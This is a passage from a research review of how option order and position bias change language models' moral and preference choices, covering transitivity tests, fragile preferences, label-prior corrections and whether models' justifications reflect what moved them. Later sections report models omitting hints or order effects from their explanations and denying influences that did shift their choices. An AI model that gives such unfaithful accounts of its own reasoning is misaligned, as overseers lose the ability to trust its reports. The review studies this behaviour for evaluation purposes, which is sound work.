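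A preference for one number could produce this result only if the original prompts nearly always listed the worse violation in the same position. That would resemble the imbalance that Oh and Demberg found in the Moral Machine scenarios, but the paper doesn't report which violation came first in each pair. If the positions were mixed, the models must have followed the content in one order and gone against it in the other, which neither position bias nor label bias would cause.

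An error in matching the reversed answers to their stories could also reverse a steady ranking. The paper contains no evidence of such an error, and one result counts against it. When Wasson and colleagues averaged over all blocks and both orders, Gemini and Grok had almost the same ranking as GPT-5.2, a steadier model. This agreement makes sense if the answers were matched correctly, because the average would then preserve each model's moral preferences, whereas a matching error would tend to cancel them out. The released token probabilities should make it possible to tell which explanation is right. Until someone checks, the size of the order effect in these three models is less certain than the table suggests.

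### One token, without reasoning

Asking for a single token doesn't by itself make choices intransitive. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* also read choices from single tokens and found transitivity scores from 0.957 to 1.000 on choices between portfolios. The moral choices look similar when measured by triples, about 98% of which had no circles, although the two measures may not match exactly. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) found that ten versions of Llama 2 and 3 generally satisfied transitivity in choice experiments designed for people. All the violations it found were in versions tuned for chat or instructions.

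The answer format still limits what the order results mean. The first token shows which number a model is inclined to write before writing anything else, and models that elaborate before answering can reach different conclusions. People who use these models for moral advice usually get an answer in sentences. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a test by Tak and colleagues in which models that used more reasoning tokens followed the standard axioms of rational choice substantially better, but that test doesn't show how reasoning would affect these 126 pairs.

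*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) treats an order reversal as a more basic failure than intransitivity. It presents each of its questions, some of them ethical, in both orders and counts a changed choice as a violation of completeness, the requirement that a decision-maker be able to compare any two options. On this view, Grok has shown no preference for 18 of the 21 pairs in the fourth block, rather than two moral rankings of the block.

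### What an average over both orders leaves out

Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles and ran the tests again. Four of the five models now passed both the majority test and the mixture test. All four ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad, and they differed only slightly on the rest. The fifth model, Llama 4, had 11 circular triples, although four of its separate sets had passed the majority test.

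The paper calls this average ranking an artifact and reports that it matched none of the models' individual sets. That is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's average ranking is the same as its ranking for the fourth block in both orders. The mismatches also vary in size. Grok's and DeepSeek's averages each differ from one of their own sets only by a swap of two adjacent principles, but Grok's average puts physical harm first while its reversed sets put it last or second to last.

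Averaging makes the mixture test easier to pass. Opposite answers in the two orders pull the average toward 50%, and any three probabilities between one third and two thirds satisfy the three-item rule. A model that always answers "1" averages 50% on every pair, so it passes both tests without comparing any of the violations.

Yet the averaged ranking is probably not just an artifact. If only noise remained after the biases cancelled, four models from different companies would be unlikely to produce nearly the same ranking. All four could well have a weak stance. It may be a response to severity rather than to principles, because in every block people rated physical harm about one point more severe than disloyalty on a five-point scale.

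The counterbalanced average can therefore be a good estimate of a model's stance but a poor description of its behavior. A model that judges physical harm worse than disloyalty 95% of the time in one order and 15% in the other averages 55%, a rate it shows in neither order. Slight average preferences like this one are enough to produce a ranking if they are consistent with one another, and that ranking looks exactly the same as one based on firm preferences.

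The paper averages over blocks and orders together, so its results don't show how much each contributed to changes in the ranking. A model can reasonably change its ranking between blocks because the stories differ, but that reason doesn't justify a change between orders. Averaging the two orders within each block and then testing the six results would have separated the effects of block and order.

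### Are people any steadier?

The experiment was modeled on a human study that used the same three tests. In that study, *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025) found that the choices of all 28 participants were consistent with both the majority test and the mixture test. A version with tight limits on error fit their choices poorly, so failing the 90% test doesn't distinguish models from people.

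People's perfect record on the other two tests is harder to compare with the models' results. Researchers have to estimate a person's choice probabilities from repeated answers, and a statistical test doesn't count departures that chance could explain as failures. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that a claim of intransitivity in an individual requires evidence "beyond a reasonable doubt". The models' probabilities came directly from the first token, and the tests made no allowance for chance in their case.

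Order affects human moral judgment too. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, had 50 people judge five versions of the trolley problem, in which killing one person saves three. Those who began with pressing a switch to divert the train gave it an average rating of 4.08 out of 6. Those who began with pushing a person off a bridge and judged the switch last gave the switch 2.68. The share who disagreed with pressing the switch was 32% in the first group and 68% in the second. The average rating for pushing was 2.16 in both groups.

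But this experiment changed the order of successive cases, not the order of two options in one question. Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people who reject the push may form a principle, such as never killing an innocent person, and apply it to the next case. A model that gets each pair in a separate prompt has no earlier judgment to carry over, so its order effect must come from the layout of the question. That effect is harder to defend as an attempt to be consistent.

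The paper's other human comparisons are even less direct. It cites *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) for reversals due to framing and ordering, but that study changed the task. According to figures in the group's 2023 poster, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, people who saw only one kind of case rated directly killing one person to save 100 as worse (0.13 on average) than indirectly killing one to save five (1.32), with higher numbers meaning more right. When people judged both kinds side by side, the average ratings were 0.59 and 0.50, a small difference in the opposite direction.

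Other changes in presentation affect moral judgments by different amounts. *Wording Effects in Moral Judgments* (O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2010) found only small differences between asking whether an act was "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* pooled 146 experiments that described the same outcomes as gains or losses. In studies that gave each person one version, the average effect was moderate, at half a standard deviation.

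These averages can't be converted into flip rates. If 50% of one group approves of an action and 30% of a group shown the other version does, presumably at least 20% of people would answer differently under the other version. The share could be much higher if some people would change in each direction. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong made a similar objection to designs that show each person only one version, and instead tested the same people under different framings.

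Wasson and colleagues therefore leave open whether order affects models more than people. A direct comparison would require showing people the same 126 pairs in both orders, far enough apart in time that they don't remember their first answers, and counting how many pairs each person reverses. A rate near 7% would match the rate for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek in the blocks where those models had a ranking in both orders.

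## Whether position breaks ties or overrides preferences

A model's choice can flip with the order of the options for two reasons. The model may have no preference between them, so position breaks the tie. Or it may prefer one option, but position overrides that preference in one of the two orders, and the model picks the option it otherwise ranks lower.

If position only breaks ties, making one option slightly better should stop the model's choice from flipping with option order, because the options are no longer tied. If position overrides preferences, the flips should continue until the gap between the options is larger than the effect of position.

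Both readings predict that flips stop once the gap between the options is wide, so finding more flips among close options doesn't show which is right. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found position bias mainly where two portfolios had similar utility. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports a similar pattern when models judge the quality of answers, and Zhou and colleagues found more flips on ambiguous scenarios.

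### A car or $3,000

*Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that position breaks ties. When GPT-4o had to choose between a car and $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it took the car. At $3,000, it answered A in both orders. The paper concludes that always answering A is how GPT-4o expresses indifference when the format demands a choice. The favored letter varies by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored B when it had no firm preference between the options.

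Three amounts are too few to establish this. If GPT-4o prefers more money to less, it can be indifferent between the car and at most one amount. If it also answered A in both orders at $2,500 and $4,000, position would override a preference in at least two of the three cases.

The paper also fitted a utility score to every outcome. These scores predicted new choices better when the paper averaged choices across the two option orders, so that always picking A counted as choosing each outcome half the time. But averaging cancels a bias toward one letter whether the model is indifferent or has a weak preference, so the better predictions don't show whether position breaks ties or overrides preferences.

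### Job applicants and paint colors

The most direct test is *Fragile preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2026), which studies choices between job applicants and between paint colors for a child's room, not moral dilemmas. Nine models chose between colors: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3 8B, Llama 4 Scout, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 32B. Three of them (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B) also chose between résumés. The researchers sorted the options into four quality tiers and compared options within a tier.

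To test whether position breaks ties or overrides preferences, the researchers asked each question in both orders at temperature 0 and again at temperature 1, where a model samples its answer from its own probabilities.

| Preference | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1, both orders combined |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Same option in both orders | That option more than half the time |
| Fragile | Order decides | One option more than half the time |
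| Indifferent | Order decides | Each option half the time |

These categories correspond to the stance and bias defined at the start of the report. At temperature 0, a choice flips when the bias is larger in magnitude than the stance. A robust preference is a stance larger than the bias, a fragile preference is a nonzero stance smaller than the bias, and indifference is a stance of exactly zero. Exact zeros should be rare, so the model probably has some preference in most cases where its choice flips at temperature 0, and the useful question is how strong that preference is.

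Yin and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose option *a* is worth 5 to a model, option *b* is worth 5.1, and being listed first adds 0.2. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the first option, which wins by 5.2 to 5.1 when *a* is first and by 5.3 to 5 when *b* is first. Suppose temperature 1 then adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option's value. The model now chooses *b* 87.5% of the time when *b* is first and 37.5% when it is second. The average is 62.5%, which reveals the preference for *b* because it would be 50% if both options were worth 5.

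The researchers ran this test on 12 color pairs, one for each tier in three models. Eight pairs showed a significant preference at temperature 1, three of them with p-values below one in a million. In these pairs, order led the model to choose the color it otherwise ranked lower. Results were similar for the résumés, including one pair in which the model chose one résumé over the other 60% to 40%. "Lower" means only that the model chose the option less often, since neither task has correct answers.

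The three strongest cases are less dramatic than their p-values suggest, because position overrode a strong preference but probably only narrowly. Each color pair had 50 answers per order, and a p-value below one in a million requires a split of about 75 to 25 across the 100 answers. If the choice flips with order at temperature 0, the split can't be more lopsided than that, since the model must choose its preferred color less than half the time in the unfavorable order and can't exceed 100% in the other. In these three pairs, the model therefore probably chose the preferred color almost always in one order and nearly half the time in the other.

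Flips may hide preferences in the other four pairs too, because 100 answers would usually miss a split of 55 to 45. The results also don't show how common flips are, because the researchers picked color pairs that had already flipped at temperature 0. They show only that a flip hid a detectable preference in eight of the 12 pairs in this small set.

Yin and colleagues also let the models declare a tie, and position effects remained, although they may have become smaller. This counts against the idea that models choose by letter only because a forced choice gives them no other way to express indifference.

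### Good options and poor ones

The models tended to choose the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. The point at which this tendency reversed differed between models and tasks.

| Model | Color tiers favoring the first option | Résumé tiers favoring the first option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Top two of four | Top one |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Top one | Top one |
| Llama 3 8B | Top three | Top two |

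When choosing among three poor options, models sometimes favored the middle one. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle color in the second-lowest tier. The researchers suggest that models compare each option with an implicit standard, and that the first option gains if it exceeds that standard and loses if it falls short. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain a preference for the middle.

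The pattern also appeared when GPT-4o-mini answered in Mandarin and Hebrew, though for different colors. In English, the model preferred blues and tended to choose the first of two blue options. In Hebrew, it preferred pastels, and this tendency shifted to pairs of pastels. This suggests that the tendency depends on how the model ranks the colors rather than on the particular colors. A fixed habit, such as always favoring A, therefore can't be the whole explanation.

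### Dilemmas with two bad options

Applying any of this to moral dilemmas is an inference. Many dilemmas offer two bad options, such as letting one group die or letting another die. If models treat these options like ugly colors, they should lean toward the last one.

The earlier evidence is mixed. GPT-4 leaned toward the last case in Oh and Demberg's balanced scenarios, but GPT-3.5 barely did. Huang found that Claude models leaned toward the last option and Google models toward the first.

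It is also unclear what counts as a poor option in a dilemma. Both actions may have terrible results even when one is clearly right. If the question asks which of two acts is worse, a terrible act may be a good answer. A better test would keep the moral conflict fixed, raise or lower the stakes for both options together, and check whether the position lean changes direction.

However, the arithmetic of fragile preferences applies to any subject, so a flip on a dilemma at temperature 0 doesn't show that the model has no moral preference. Asking about the dilemma repeatedly, in both orders and at a higher temperature, could reveal one, but we can't infer from the color and résumé results how often it would.

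### A probability attached to the label

One proposed cause is that a model gives some labels a higher probability before taking the options into account. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested this with exam questions on 20 models that are now obsolete. Moving every correct answer to A raised Llama-30B's accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

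GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer, with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points. Shuffling the letters so that they no longer matched particular lines left the standard deviation at 5.1, but removing the letters reduced it to 1.0. This model's bias therefore seemed to depend more on an option's letter than on its line. Llama-30B and some other models still had a pronounced bias without letters.

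The correction that Zheng and colleagues propose, called PriDe, assumes that the probability of a label is proportional to the label's own prior times the model's belief in the text beside it. It works as follows:

1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5%.
2. Ask each one several times, keeping the labels in place and rotating the texts so that every text appears once beside every label.
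3. For each label, average the logarithms of its probabilities, convert the averages back and scale them to sum to 1. This gives the prior for that question. The texts cancel out because each has appeared once beside every label.
4. Average these priors over the sample.
5. Ask each remaining question once, divide each label's probability by its prior, and rescale.

Suppose a model chooses between texts X and Y. With X beside A, it gives A 80% and B 20%. When the texts are swapped, it gives each letter 50%. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.632 for A and √(0.2 × 0.5) = 0.316 for B, which rescale to a prior of two thirds for A and one third for B. Dividing the original probabilities by this prior gives 1.2 for X and 0.6 for Y, or 67% and 33% after rescaling. The swapped layout gives the same result.

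On a new question, the model assigns 60% to A and 40% to B. Dividing these by the prior gives 0.9 and 1.2, so the corrected choice is B, with 57% after rescaling. On this account, the prior had overridden a weak preference for the text beside B. In the study, PriDe mostly changed answers the models had low confidence in.

PriDe doesn't require the correct answer, so it could in principle work on dilemmas. But it assumes that the prior doesn't depend on the options, whereas the color experiment found a bias that reversed with the options' quality. A prior estimated on mild dilemmas might therefore be wrong for grave ones. PriDe also requires the probabilities of the labels, or many repeated answers to estimate them. As Didenko and colleagues point out, commercial models rarely provide these probabilities, so the practical remedy is to present the options in several orders. Their review also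 finds that later studies report different directions for the bias.

*SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) estimates position bias from prompts without meaningful content. It also shows why an even spread of answers can mislead. Removing the labels and shuffling the options made Claude 3 Haiku choose each position almost equally often, but its accuracy fell from 67.6% to 23.8%, about what guessing would achieve with four options.

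Training and examples in the prompt may also contribute to position bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and warns that reward models could pass it on to the models they help train. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found less bias in larger models on exam questions, but notes that worked examples can introduce another bias if some labels mark the correct answer more often than others.

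### Do reasoning models favor the last option?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) proposes that these models favor the last option because their training texts move from reasoning to a conclusion. A model might then treat earlier options as steps and the last one as the conclusion.

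Models had to pick which of two answers people had preferred, with the preferred answer placed either first or last. The table shows accuracy when the preferred answer was last minus accuracy when it was first, in percentage points, for four sets of questions. A positive number means the model leaned toward the last option.

| Model | Emerton | Orca | Py | Truthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | +25 | +11 | +3 | +5 |
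| R1-70b (reasoning) | +11 | −5 | +5 | +9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +54 | +32 | +32 | +20 |
| GPT-4o | −14 | −4 | −6 | +7 |

Support for the hypothesis that reasoning causes the lean toward the last option is weak. DeepSeek-V3 isn't a reasoning model, yet it leaned that way more than DeepSeek-R1 on every set, and R1-70b's results are mixed. Wang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's models share training data that produces the lean. They may be right, and if so, reasoning is a less likely cause. On factual questions, where R1 could work out the answer, its lean largely disappeared.

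Inserting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers increased the preference for the later one. But that phrase suggests the writer is having second thoughts about what came before, so a model could respond to it even if it doesn't normally treat the first option as a step in an argument.

Newer results don't show a general preference for the first or last option either. In *PerSo* (2026), models chose between two persuaders shown in random order. Twelve of 15 models picked the first between 45% and 58% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma-27B picked the second 60% to 65.5% of the time. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that GPT-5 mini leaned toward the last option in a forced choice and toward the first when it restated its answer freely. A general habit of treating the last option as a conclusion would not produce that reversal.

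### How a strong pull hides a preference

Whatever its cause, a strong pull can make a clear preference look like near-indifference. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI AI Bias*, give an example from choices between texts written by people and by models. Suppose a model takes the first option 80% of the time regardless of content. In the other 20% of cases, it follows its preference and chooses the model-written text 90% of the time. Each text stands first equally often, so the model-written text wins half of the choices that position decides. Its overall share is

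0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

The model chooses the model-written text 98% of the time when it is first and 18% of the time when it is second. Averaged over both orders, the 90% preference shows up as only 58%. At temperature 0, the model would always take the likelier answer, which is the first option in both orders, so its choices would split evenly between the two texts.

In this example, position decides 80% of choices, but 90% of answers name the first option because it also wins half of the remaining choices. If only 80% of answers named the first option, position would decide 60% of choices, and the same preference would be measured as 66%.

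The estimate of a 90% hidden preference also assumes that each answer depends entirely on position or entirely on content. If the two effects multiply instead, as PriDe assumes, the same rates of 98% and 18% imply a preference of about 77%. The data show which text the model favors, but not how strongly it would favor that text if position had no effect.

In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, which reanalyzes a later version of these experiments, order decided between 8% and 84% of the items in a run, with a median of 40%. Position effects can also hide a preference in hiring choices. When GPT-4o-mini compared a man with a woman in the experiment by Yin and colleagues, it chose the candidate in its favored position 92.8% of the time. In nearly all the other cases it chose the woman, but women received only 54.8% of its choices overall.

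## What models say when order has moved the choice

When option order has changed a model's choice, the model can still give a good reason for what it chose. Most of the main order studies didn't collect these reasons. Zhou and colleagues compared the probabilities of two labels, Takemoto asked for the name of a case, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* used a prompt with the instruction "Respond with only a number". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected explanations of everyday conflicts, but always listed the possible verdicts in the same order.

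### Reasoning recorded in both orders

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested Gemma-4 4B, a small open model from Google, on the MoralChoice scenarios. They presented each scenario with its options in both orders and let the model write out its reasoning before answering. Reversing the options changed its verdict in 14.3% of the high-ambiguity scenarios. Some of these changes are probably noise, because the model sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.7. The test did not measure whether the model's reasons changed.

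The researchers then trained the model to argue better. It wrote several arguments about each dilemma, compared them in pairs and received a reward for the ones it judged stronger. After training, reversing the order changed only 6.6% of its verdicts. Its arguments also sounded more decisive, using "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often.

A lower flip rate on dilemmas is weak evidence that a model's arguments, rather than option order, now decide its choices. Four arbitrary worked examples in the prompt lowered the untrained model's flip rate to 4.3%, even lower than the trained model's. In everyday conflicts, the trained model still sided with the narrator about as often as before training (44.0% against 45.3%). When it compared pairs of arguments in both orders, its preference changed in 38.5% of them, up from about 30%.

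*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* also recorded models' reasoning with the options in both orders. The models chose which of two groups to save, such as five young people or six old ones. The audit measured the effect of added sentences, such as a user's stated preference, so it pooled the two orders. Sorting the recorded reasoning by option order would easily show whether the reasons change along with the choices. Without such a comparison, the case against models' justifications rests on an argument and on evidence from related experiments.

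### What a pair of opposite answers proves

The following answers are constructed, not taken from any model. They concern the dying woman who asks her child to help her end her life. When the prompt lists assisting first, the model assists and explains that a competent adult has the right to decide how her own life ends. When the prompt lists refusing first, the model refuses and explains that nobody may intentionally kill an innocent person, even out of love. The argument against these justifications has four premises and a conclusion:

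1. The choice changed because the order changed.
2. Each justification cites only the content of the dilemma: autonomy in one order, the duty not to kill in the other.
3. The content was the same in both orders.
4. Something that stayed the same can't by itself explain why the answers differed.
5. So the stated reasons don't explain the difference between the answers.

A swap test guarantees the third premise by design, and anyone can check the second by reading the answers. The first premise is the hardest to establish, because a model can also change its answer between runs of an identical prompt. A single pair of opposite answers is therefore weak evidence of an order effect, even if the contrast between the two justifications is striking.

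Repeated runs can show that option order affects a model's choices, but not which answers it changed. Suppose that in 100 runs of each order, the model chooses to assist 80 times when that option comes first and 40 times when it comes second. Order accounts for the 40 extra answers, but all 80 may contain the same paragraph about autonomy, so a reader can't tell which ones depended on order.

Autonomy can't explain why the model assisted in one order and refused in the other, but it may still be part of why the model assisted at all. Both considerations may have influenced the choice but been so closely balanced that order decided it.

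Changing the story would help test this. Suppose the woman's brother makes the request, and she has never said what she wants. If the model's rates of assisting in the two orders fall from 80% and 40% to 30% and 5%, her consent mattered in both orders. If the rates stay the same and the model cites mercy instead of autonomy, its earlier appeal to autonomy probably had little to do with the choice.

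A prompt that asks a model to justify its choice can reasonably mean "what supports this option?" rather than "what caused this answer?". Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, call an explanation faithful if it truthfully reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. By that standard, a justification that leaves out the effect of order is incomplete. It is false only if the model also claims that nothing besides its stated reasons affected the choice.

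### Influences that explanations leave out

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) published the classic demonstration that models' explanations can omit what influenced their answers, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave older models worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models' explanations didn't mention this pattern, even when it had led them to a wrong answer. The experiment tested a label bias created by the examples, not the effect of the order of two options in a dilemma.

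Afolabi and colleagues tried something similar on 100 medical exam questions with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. Each prompt contained three worked examples whose correct answer was always B. When the correct answer to the test question was not B, the models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. None of the models' explanations mentioned position, but the pattern in the examples had almost no effect on their answers.

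A direct hint had a much larger effect than position. When the prompt included a hint naming a wrong option, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude mentioned it in about half of these cases. Recent models can therefore follow an influence without reporting it. The weak effect of position on these questions may not carry over to dilemmas, because the models answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly without hints, so position had little room to change their choices.

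In the influence audit, the researchers went beyond omissions and asked models directly, after a choice, whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence it and, if so, whether this had affected the choice. Some sentences backfired, significantly shifting choices away from the group they recommended. In 78% of trials with these sentences, the model identified the sentence and denied that it had any effect. Models differed a good deal, however. DeepSeek V3.2 admitted the effect 92% of the time in its few backfires on the task of choosing whom to save.

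Some of these denials may be true, because the backfire is a change in how often a model makes a choice. For example, GPT-5.2 without reasoning saved the old 42% of the time, but only 26% of the time when the user expressed a preference for saving them. That difference requires only 16 of every 100 answers to change, so a denial could be true in the other 84.

Researchers could ask a model a similar question about option order, namely whether reversing the options would have changed its choice. They could then reverse the options many times and compare the prediction with the results. If the model confidently predicts the same choice but often switches, it has made a false claim about its own behavior, which goes further than failing to mention the effect of order.

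### Reasons before and after the decision

A model's reasons can also depend on whether it gives them before or after it chooses. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, by Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, compared reasons given before and after the choice in 640 trolley problems. A second model sorted the reasons into consequentialist ones, which appeal to outcomes such as the number of lives saved, and deontological ones, which appeal to duties and principles such as treating everyone equally.

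The study's score is the share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones. On average, models gave more deontological reasons when they reasoned before choosing (a negative score), but more consequentialist reasons when they explained a choice they had already made (a score of 0.230). This suggests that an explanation after the fact isn't simply a report of the reasoning the model would have written beforehand.

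But the models' choices also changed between the two formats. The utility score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model saves the larger group more often, differed by 0.15, and different choices need different reasons. Comparing only the dilemmas in which a model made the same choice both times would show how much of the shift in reasons comes from timing alone, but it would not show the effect of option order.

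Kasat, Singh and colleagues (*Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, 2026) examined whether models' reasons match their choices. They classified more than 600 responses from 13 models to six dilemmas, using Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the responses, compared with about 20% for people. Some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, used this principled language but made choices that the researchers considered more typical of the third or fourth stage.

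Kasat and colleagues call this "moral decoupling", but it is weaker than finding that a model argues for one action and chooses the opposite. Kohlberg designed his stages to classify reasons, and people at the same stage can reach opposite decisions, so it is debatable whether a choice can have a stage. Reasons and choices were also strongly associated overall, with a Cramér's V of 0.61. The uniformity of the language is more useful for studying order effects, because if a model produces principled arguments in almost every dilemma, their presence is poor evidence of what decided the choice.

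*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* is more relevant to option order, although it studies financial choices. It compared the position bias of four small models when they answered directly and when they explained their reasoning first. An estimate of zero means no position bias.

| Model | Bias without reasoning | Bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 2.628 |
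| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 | 1.520 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 2.134 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.305 | −1.141 |

When the models wrote out their reasoning, the position bias grew in three of them and reversed in the fourth, Qwen 3. The paper suggests that the written reasoning may rationalize the bias or introduce a new dependence on what the model has already written. Qwen 3's reversal fits the second explanation better, because reasoning that only rationalized an existing bias should have kept its direction. But the request to explain could itself have changed the bias. Reasoning also generally made the models' choices more deterministic, which may account for some of the growth in the other three.

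### Reasons that name a real flaw

Dilemmas have no answer key, so it is hard to tell whether a model's reasons respond to something real. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by taking experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and planting one methodological flaw in a copy of each. A typical design was about 1,050 words, and the edit changed 2% of the text. Models had to choose the sounder design in both orders. The 1,858 pairs are harder than average because the researchers removed those that a group of models had solved in both orders.

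Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only one order on 871 pairs, a flip rate of 47%. GPT-5.5 flipped on 261 pairs, or 14%. Each model mostly answered once per order, so these rates include noise.

For every pair that a model got right in only one order, the researchers checked the reasoning behind the correct choice. They gave a judge model a description of the planted flaw and asked whether the reasoning identified it. They checked 8,781 of these choices across 19 models.

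| What the reasoning identified | Share of answers (%) |
|---|---|
| The planted flaw and why it matters | 85.5 |
| The altered part of the design, but a different problem with it | 14.4 |
| No flaw | 0.1 |

Two other judge models rechecked 80 of the answers in the top row. One agreed on 79 of them and the other on 73. Most of the correct choices were therefore not blind guesses based on position. A model can show a strong order effect and still give a reason that is relevant and true.

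This doesn't rule out rationalization, though. The two designs were almost identical, so a model that favored the first and then looked for a problem with the second would probably find the planted flaw whenever the second design had it. Its reason would be correct even though position bias had prompted the search.

The check covered only the order in which the model was right. The reasoning in the other order would show whether the model missed the flaw, which would mean order changed what it detected, or identified the flaw but excused it, which would mean order changed how much the flaw counted.

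Ebadian and colleagues found examples of the second kind. One model called the exclusion of failures from a win-rate calculation a "red flag" when the sound design came first, but a strength when it came second. More generally, models that chose the flawed design often mentioned the relevant issue but dismissed it as standard practice, or accepted the justification given in the flawed design. The researchers selected these examples to illustrate types of error, so the examples don't show how common each type is.

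Order also affected the reasoning when it didn't change the answer. On pairs that a model got right in both orders, several models, including GPT-5.5 and the Claude Opus models, tended to reason for longer and report less confidence when the sound design came second. This suggests that order can change how a model weighs the options, not only which letter it picks at the end.

### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

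Suppose repeated runs have shown that order changes a model's choice in a dilemma, and its reasons change as well. There are at least four possible explanations:

- **Rationalization:** order decides the choice, and the model then produces reasons to fit it.
- **Tie-breaking:** the reasons for each option carry real weight but nearly balance, so order settles the choice.
- **Order-dependent attention:** order changes which considerations the model notices or how heavily it weighs them, and those considerations then decide the choice.
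- **Mislabelling:** the model's reasoning favours one option, but it names the label of the other.

The table shows what each explanation predicts in three tests. In the second, the model lists and ranks the relevant considerations before anyone asks it to choose. In the third, researchers rewrite the story so that the reason the model gave no longer applies.

| Explanation | Which option do the reasons support? | Are the ranked considerations the same in both orders? | What happens when the stated reason no longer applies? |
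|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | The one the model names | Yes | The choice stays and the model gives a new reason |
| Tie-breaking | The one the model names | Yes | The model chooses that option less often in both orders |
| Order-dependent attention | The one the model names | No | The model chooses that option less often, mainly in the order where it gave the reason |
| Mislabelling | The other one | Yes | The reasoning changes, but the label may still not match it |

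Mislabelling is the easiest error to detect. The influence audit examined a sample of cases in which models chose to save the smaller group without an added sentence pushing them to. In 38 of these cases, or 11.4%, the main stated reason was to save more lives. DeepSeek V3.2 produced 36 of the 38, and the researchers think it confused the two options. Such errors are rare overall, since models with reasoning chose the larger group about 97% of the time when the prompt contained no added sentence.

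Mislabelling causes an order effect only if a model names the wrong option more often in one order than in the other, as Llama-3.1-70B seemed to when (B) was printed before (A) in Oh and Demberg's study. Even frequent errors add noise but no bias if they are equally common in both orders. A content swap keeps the labels in their usual order, so mislabelling is a less likely explanation for an order effect there.

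Evaluators can use factual questions to check whether a model has mixed up the option labels. *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (2026) describes a community group that can either keep its promise to run a workshop for four people or run a different one for seven. An evaluator asks which option the group should choose, which one keeps the promise and which one serves more people, each in a separate prompt and in both orders. A model that mixes up the labels should also get the factual questions wrong, though the paper gives only hypothetical answers. Asking for a free-text answer, without printed options, would avoid labels.

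If option order only breaks ties, flips should disappear when one option is clearly better. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had models compare the quality of two arguments, a 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma flipped on 16.6% of pairs that people rated about equally and on 2.6% of those where people strongly preferred one. Most of its flips may therefore have been close calls. The 4-billion-parameter version still flipped on 22.7% of the clear pairs, and near-ties can't explain those flips, at least if the pairs that were clear to people were also clear to the model.

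Rationalization and order-dependent attention are harder to separate, because both can produce a sensible argument for the option the model chooses. Having the model write its reasons before its choice isn't enough to distinguish them, since it may already favor one option when it begins to write. Researchers could measure that early preference by reading the probabilities of the two labels before the reasoning starts. If the preference depends on order and almost always matches the final choice, the reasoning is probably rationalization. If the order effect appears only during the reasoning, order must be affecting the considerations themselves, perhaps because the model treats earlier options as steps toward the last one, as Wang and colleagues propose.

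Another test is to insert the argument that a model wrote under one option order into the prompt with the other order, then ask for a choice. If the choice still follows position, the argument had little influence. If it follows the argument, the result is more ambiguous, because models tend to continue a text consistently and might follow any argument in the prompt. Inserting an equally long argument for the other option would show how much of the effect comes from that tendency.
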